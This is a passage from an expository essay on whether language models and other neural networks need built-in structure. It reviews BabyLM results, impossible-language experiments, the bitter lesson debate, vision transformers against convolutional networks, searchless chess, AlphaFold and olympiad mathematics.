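Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from 6 million to 60 million. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million by the age of 13. The largest model in Warstadt and Bowman's 2022 chart comparing people with models was GPT-3, which was trained on 200 billion words, 2,000 times as many as a child hears by 13. For Llama 3, the ratio is about 150,000. The data gap has widened as models have improved, so the success of the largest ones has become weaker evidence about children.

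The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tries to remove this advantage. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The tests include the sentence pairs of BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues compared the best models from the first three rounds with related ones. The 2023 winner chose correctly in 80% of pairs after training on 10 million words and in 85% after 100 million. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, reached 86% after 100 million. People score about 90% individually and 96% when their judgements are pooled.

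*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the main category, none of the leading entries trained on 100 million words had a better overall score than GPT-BERT. However, some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models can therefore now learn much of ordinary English grammar without training on trillions of words.

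Limiting the number of words doesn't make a model's training like a child's learning. The models can train on the same text ten times, while a child normally hears each sentence once. Only about 19% of the 2024 winner's training text was transcribed speech, and the rest came from written sources. The first three rounds centred on English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth with a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

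Training language models on text closer to what children hear has not clearly improved their grammar. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models learn differently from children, whose learning should depend on their environment. This inference is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to children matters. Among the Tsimane, a people of forager-farmers, children hear very little such speech and still learn to talk.

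Visual experience might provide some of what the text lacks. In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera that a child had worn over about a year and a half. The network learned to match words such as "ball" to new pictures. This is good evidence that a child's experience contains enough information to learn some word meanings, but the study didn't test grammar.

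### The constructions that small models miss

BLiMP mostly tests common grammar, while the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about constructions for which children hear little or no direct evidence. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, whose results on questions were discussed in the previous section, tested transformers on four such constructions. The table shows the transformers' accuracy and the ages at which children succeed. Guessing would give the transformers 50% accuracy.

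| Construction | Example of the contrast | Children | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | "The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself" | 58% at about 4, 89% at 6 | 53% | 73% |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot come from) | "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?", not "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" | 55% at 3–4, 93% at 4–5 | 68% | 82% |
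| Yes/no questions | "Will the man who did read the book leave?", not "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 38% at 3–4, 80% at about 5 | 55% | 52% |
| "Wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?", not "Who do you wanna laugh?" | No comparable scores | 65% | 92% |

The children produced sentences or acted them out, while the transformers assigned probabilities, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The transformers' figure for islands also averages three types, while the children's covers only the type in the example. But the trends differ clearly. Children improve rapidly on yes/no questions between three and five, while the transformers do not improve. On reflexives the transformers improve, but after training on 100 million words they are still well below six-year-olds, who have heard far fewer words.

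Yang and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that Warstadt and Bowman recommend. They removed the sentences that directly support the correct rule over its rival, which made up about 0.2% of the text for yes/no questions and 0.07% for reflexives. Removing them made no consistent difference. Transformers trained on 10 million words with none of these sentences scored between 53% and 78% on the four constructions. Even the lowest score was slightly but reliably above chance, though far below what consistently following the rule would give. The transformers had therefore learned something from indirect evidence, which counts against the strongest form of Chomsky's argument.

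The high score on "wanna" needs careful interpretation too. Yang and colleagues also tested a simple program that predicts each word from the previous four and cannot represent a clause. Trained on 10 million words, it scored 67% on "wanna", slightly better than the transformer. At that scale, a network could succeed by learning which words tend to occur together. With 100 million words, the transformer scored 92% and the simple program 74%, so the transformer had probably learned more than which words occur together.

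The small models might fall behind because they lack conversation, gestures or a view of the world, so none of this establishes that children need an innate grammar. Bazin and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion. Results from models trained on child-sized data neither refute nor prove Chomsky's argument.

### Languages that no child would learn

Some linguists object instead that language models learn too much. Andrea Moro and colleagues argue that there are impossible languages, which could work for communication but could not be learned naturally by children. They say that if a language model learns these as well as it learns English, it is a poor guide to human language. In line with this objection, Mitchell and Bowers reported in 2020 that recurrent networks learned number agreement even in sentence structures that occur in no natural language and that people struggle to process.

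In 2024, Julie Kallini, Isabel Papadimitriou and three colleagues tested the idea more directly by comparing how well language models learn English and altered versions of it. One alteration reversed the words, and another moved every even-numbered word to the front:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| English | the cat sat on the mat |
| Reversed | mat the on sat cat the |
| Even-numbered words first | cat on mat the sat the |

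Anyone who knows the rule can undo either change, so the altered text contains as much information as the original. A perfect predictor would predict both equally well overall. If a network predicts the altered text less well, it must have an inductive bias that suits English better. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the study, report that every altered version was harder to learn than English.

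Bowers and Mitchell, however, said in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article that only two of the impossible languages were harder to learn. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misrepresents the findings. But even on their account, the altered languages were only harder to learn, and they agree that language models can learn more than human languages. They add that people may be able to as well. In a 2003 experiment, people learned rules from an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real ones. This is a fair point about learning in general, but Moro's claim is about what children pick up naturally, which that experiment did not test.

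Both sides can use the result because a bias towards human languages makes the networks more like people, which helps those who want to study language with them, but also less like blank slates. If the bias were specific to language, the networks' success would no longer show that a learner can do without such a bias. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an opponent of nativism therefore has to show both that the networks prefer human languages and that this preference comes from something more general.

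Futrell and Mahowald's main candidate is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Many other kinds of data have a similar property, so a bias towards it need not be linguistic. Such a bias could explain why moving the even-numbered words is harmful, since this separates neighbours. It doesn't obviously explain why reversed text is difficult, since reversal keeps every word as close to its neighbours as before. Kallini and a co-author, Christopher Potts, now suggest using the pattern of successes and failures to work out which biases the networks have. Papadimitriou told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "there's no animal model of language", so networks are the first things researchers can use for experiments of this kind.

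### A network that starts with a prior

If a strong innate bias gives children their advantage, a network might need one too. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) gave a network such a bias without adding symbolic components.

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to different hypotheses before it sees any data. Bayesian models of learning state their priors explicitly, which lets them learn from few examples but makes them hard to use on ordinary text. McCoy and Griffiths transferred a prior of this kind into a network's starting weights:

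- A program generates many small formal languages, choosing those that the prior favours more often. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "some number of *a*s, then the same number of *b*s", which gives ab, aabb and aaabbb.
- The network tries to learn each language from a few examples, always beginning with the same starting weights.
- An outer algorithm adjusts those starting weights so that later attempts go better.

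After many rounds, the starting weights lead the network towards the kinds of rule that the prior favours, and it can learn a new formal language from few examples. The technique resembles Lake and Baroni's method for training a transformer to combine words, except that here learning a new language changes the weights.

Nativists can reasonably cite this result. The network learns quickly because it starts with a strong bias, and that bias is built in relative to any new language. In Elman's terms it is close to innate content, since it consists of particular starting weights. But the result is a difficulty for critics who assume that strong initial structure must consist of symbols and rules, because this network has only weights, which it learned. Symbols did enter through the training examples, since people chose the prior and every formal language followed an exact rule. The experiment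 therefore supports both the nativists' view that learning from little data requires a strong bias and the empiricists' view that learning can produce one.

It is unclear whether evolution did something similar. The method sets every starting weight separately, and a genome is too small to do that for a brain. Formal languages are also much simpler than English.

The bias also has to suit what the learner is trying to learn. In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), Tal Linzen wrote that researchers should ask whether any proposed innate constraint helps a learner. Of the three biases that Yang and colleagues built into their transformers, parse trees helped with reflexives and yes/no questions, while nested brackets combined with a memory limit helped with islands. It is unclear whether children have several biases or one that covers all these cases.

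## Hand-designed structure against learning at scale

Engineers can give a network any starting structure they know how to program, and the engineering claim is that they should. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) described one way to test this, in which researchers take a system that works well, remove as much of its built-in structure as they can, and see whether it still works. He warned that a success would apply only to similar tasks.

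Researchers have since removed or replaced hand-designed parts in systems that recognise images, play chess, predict the shapes of proteins and prove theorems. Few of these changes were controlled experiments, because the newer system often also had more data or computing power.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in human knowledge get better results at first, but their progress levels off, and methods that can use far more computation overtake theirs. In 1997, for example, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most computer chess researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game. In speech recognition,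 statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

Sutton would still build in "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", but not ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation. He therefore treats search as a general method, whereas Marcus counts it as innate structure. Sutton also cites image recognition as a success for learning, but the networks he had in mind do build in a symmetry. They use convolution, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

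His lesson is hard to refute because it concerns the long run. If a designed system is ahead today, he can call this the short-term gain he predicted. A more informative test is whether the advantage shrinks as data and computing power grow.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human design had only moved elsewhere, since people still choose the architecture and collect and label the training data. He mentions an image network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light. An engineer could build this ability in, or collect and label enough pictures for a network to learn it, but Brooks thinks the labelling builds in knowledge just as much. He wants to compare the total cost of each approach, including human work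 and electricity.

This is a good point about labelled pictures, but it is less convincing for language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. Brooks also made a testable prediction that if a network had to learn to recognise objects anywhere in a picture without convolution, training it would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

### Image recognition without convolution

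Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, ran something close to this test. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch's position vector starts out random, so at first the vectors don't indicate which patches are next to each other. Some spatial structure is still built in, since each patch keeps neighbouring pixels together and the network applies the same weights to every patch.

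"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers with ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, after training both on different numbers of labelled pictures. With 9 million pictures, a vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet of about the same speed. With 90 million or more, it did better. With the full set of about 300 million, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much computing as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Brooks's prediction about computing was wrong here, but the transformers needed far more labelled pictures, which are part of the total cost he considers.

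The trained transformers had learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. Patches that were close together, or in the same row or column, had similar position vectors, and some attention heads in early layers attended mainly to nearby patches. Position vectors hand-designed for two dimensions did not work significantly better than the learned ones.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". But convolutional networks can be trained at large scale too. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a more recent convolutional design on about 4 billion labelled pictures and compared it with published results for vision transformers trained on about 3 billion. The table gives the accuracy of both on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The transformers' computing times are estimates.

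| Network | Convolution | Training time (processor-core hours) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Yes | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | No | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | No | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | No | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With this much data, convolution made almost no difference. Smith and colleagues see this as support for the bitter lesson, because data and computing power mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result does not support Sutton's further claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds progress back.

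### Chess without search

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A Monte Carlo tree search program uses both to explore possible continuations, spends more time on the better ones, and plays the move it has explored most. DeepMind's engineers wrote the search program, so Marcus counted AlphaZero as evidence for built-in structure. He noted that DeepMind had not succeeded at complex board games without tree search, and doubted that it would do as well if it removed more of the human knowledge.

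DeepMind's MuZero (2020) kept tree search but learned its own model of how a game unfolds, so the search no longer needed the rules to simulate moves. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches extensively, rate every legal move in each position. The transformer, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these ratings from the position, written as a line of text. It plays the move it rates highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

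They also held a tournament between programs. Its ratings are not comparable to ratings from games against people. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. A policy network suggests moves.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
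| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

A network can thus play chess very well without search, but search still helps a lot. Leela's rating is 566 points higher with search than without it. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a player with that lead should score about 96% against the lower-rated player.

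Search also played a large part in the transformer's training. Stockfish's 15.3 billion ratings would have taken a single machine about 24 years to compute. Brooks's reply fits this case well, because the engineers removed search from the player but still used it to produce the training data. They also needed some search during play, because the transformer sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game when several moves all looked certain to win. In those positions, they let Stockfish choose among the winning moves.

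### Look-ahead that a network learned

Leela's training games come from tree search, and its policy network learns to predict how often the search explored each move. The network could do this by recognising familiar patterns or working out what will happen next. Jenner and colleagues tested the policy network without search on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4. The network is a transformer with a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace one square's vector with the same square's vector from a slightly altered board. When they did this in a middle layer for the square the player would move to on the following turn,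 such as h4, the average effect was comparable to a fall in the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For most other squares, even the largest effect was comparable, on average, to a fall from 50% to 37%.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. A simple probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers several lines of play.

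This is good evidence that look-ahead can arise from training. But the researchers chose puzzles that were likely to require it, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position. The network also doesn't always play the correct move even when an earlier layer has computed it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right solution but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer play, and 87% of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When they edited the activations to counteract this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

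A conventional search program that finds a forced checkmate will play it. In Leela's network, look-ahead is one of several influences on the move, which may be partly why adding tree search helps so much.

### Protein shapes with less built-in geometry

In his Noema reply to Browning and LeCun, Marcus gave AlphaFold 2 as an example of the power of innate structure. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in full in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers built in a good deal of geometry. One part of the network represents each amino acid as a rigid object with a position and an orientation, and uses a form of attention that gives the same result if the whole protein is moved or turned. Another part updates the representation of each pair of amino acids using the pairs that each of them forms with a third, because the distances from A to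 B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, has a simpler design. It starts with atoms in random positions and repeatedly corrects their coordinates. The part that makes these corrections has no built-in rule for handling a molecule's rotation, so it has to learn from examples in many orientations. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA and small drug-like molecules, and it predicts more accurately how proteins bind to one another.

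DeepMind kept some of the hand-designed structure in AlphaFold 3, which still processes amino acids in groups of three. The new method tended to predict neat shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. To reduce these errors, DeepMind added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so the simpler system learned partly from the more structured one. DeepMind changed too many things at once for a comparison of the two systems to show how much the built-in geometry helped.

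### Olympiad problems with and without a formal language

Mathematics is a harder test for learning, because a proof is a symbolic structure. In 2024, DeepMind's entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People first translated the problems into Lean. A language model then guided a tree search through possible steps, and the system reached silver-medal standard. A year later, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard.

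Lampinen argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that removing the requirement for strictly checkable steps improved the results. This is plausible, since mathematicians often have an idea before they know how to justify it. But language models also had a year to improve, so the comparison does not show how much Lean had held back the earlier system. Medals also don't measure the benefit of having a computer confirm that a Lean proof is valid, rather than needing a person to check a proof in ordinary language.

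In 2026, language models settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial equations can be reversed using other polynomials. They also disproved the unit distance conjecture, about 80 years old, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The models could not have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a social media post, but the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

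The models were general-purpose rather than designed for mathematics, which is strong evidence against the claim that engineers must design mathematical structure into a network before it can do original mathematics. It is unclear how much the models relied on tools. Lampinen notes that the full details are not public, and that the models probably wrote equations or even programs while working.

### Do tools make a system symbolic?

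Many language models can use a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes and returns the results. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count this as neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They say the same of DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system and consider AlphaFold similar in spirit. They think people who overlook the interpreter give the network too much credit. In a footnote, they say it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a program built to solve logic problems.

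Lampinen replies that such tools are not the intelligence itself, and that the network supplies the intuition that drives a proof. A mathematician may check a calculation with algebra software, but we don't conclude from this that the mathematician's mind is a symbol system.

They disagree partly because Marcus is describing the whole system and Lampinen is describing the network. The structures in this section differ both in where they are and in where they came from:

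| Structure | Location | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | The network's wiring | Built in |
| Layout of the picture in a vision transformer | Position vectors and attention heads | Learned |
| AlphaZero's tree search | A program around the network | Built in |
| Leela's look-ahead | The network's activations and attention heads | Learned from the results of a built-in search |
| Lean in the 2024 olympiad system | A language and a checker outside the network | Built in, and required for every proof |
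| Code interpreter | A tool outside the network | Built in, but the network learns when and how to use it |
| Equations that a model writes as it reasons | The model's own text | People invented the notation, and the network learned to use it |

Marcus is right that a language model with a code interpreter is a hybrid. The interpreter is also relevant to the engineering claim, since engineers build whole systems, but it supports that claim less than AlphaZero's search does. AlphaZero's designers had to decide how the program would reason about a game, whereas a language model connected to Python determines what to compute when it works on a theorem.

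Belle and Marcus go further and suggest that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". The gold-medal system of 2025 is a counterexample if it did all its reasoning in ordinary language, as Lampinen reports. A better test would be to give the same model the same research problems with and without its tools. If it did much worse without them, the built-in symbols would do more than save time.

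### Where designed structure still wins

Convolution's advantage at 9 million pictures still matters because many users have far fewer. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that vision transformers still perform clearly worse than convolutional networks when trained from scratch on small datasets. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) reports that small transformers often do worse even with plenty of data, and that transformers learn the spatial biases only with a large enough model, enough data and long enough training.

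Other kinds of design can help too. In *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026), a standard vision transformer trained on half of a 100-category dataset classified 37.66% of images correctly, while a modified version classified 79.17% correctly. The researchers attribute the gain partly to combining several of the network's own predictions, a technique that isn't specific to images.

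Engineers can also use designed structure in training and leave it out of the finished system. In *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, a convolutional network acts as a teacher for a vision transformer. Engineers discard the teacher after training, and the transformer keeps what it learned. Similarly, in chess, a network learned from a search program and then played without it.

Hand-designed structure can reduce computation even when data are plentiful. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that a Leela transformer adapted to chess plays better than their own general transformer of similar size and needs less computation.

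Marcus points out that learning can also be dangerous. A young ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn to climb by falling, and a robot that can already walk when it leaves the factory avoids a similar risk. Cheaper computing reduces this risk only if the robot can practise in an accurate enough simulation. Someone has to build that simulation or collect the data from which a network can learn one.
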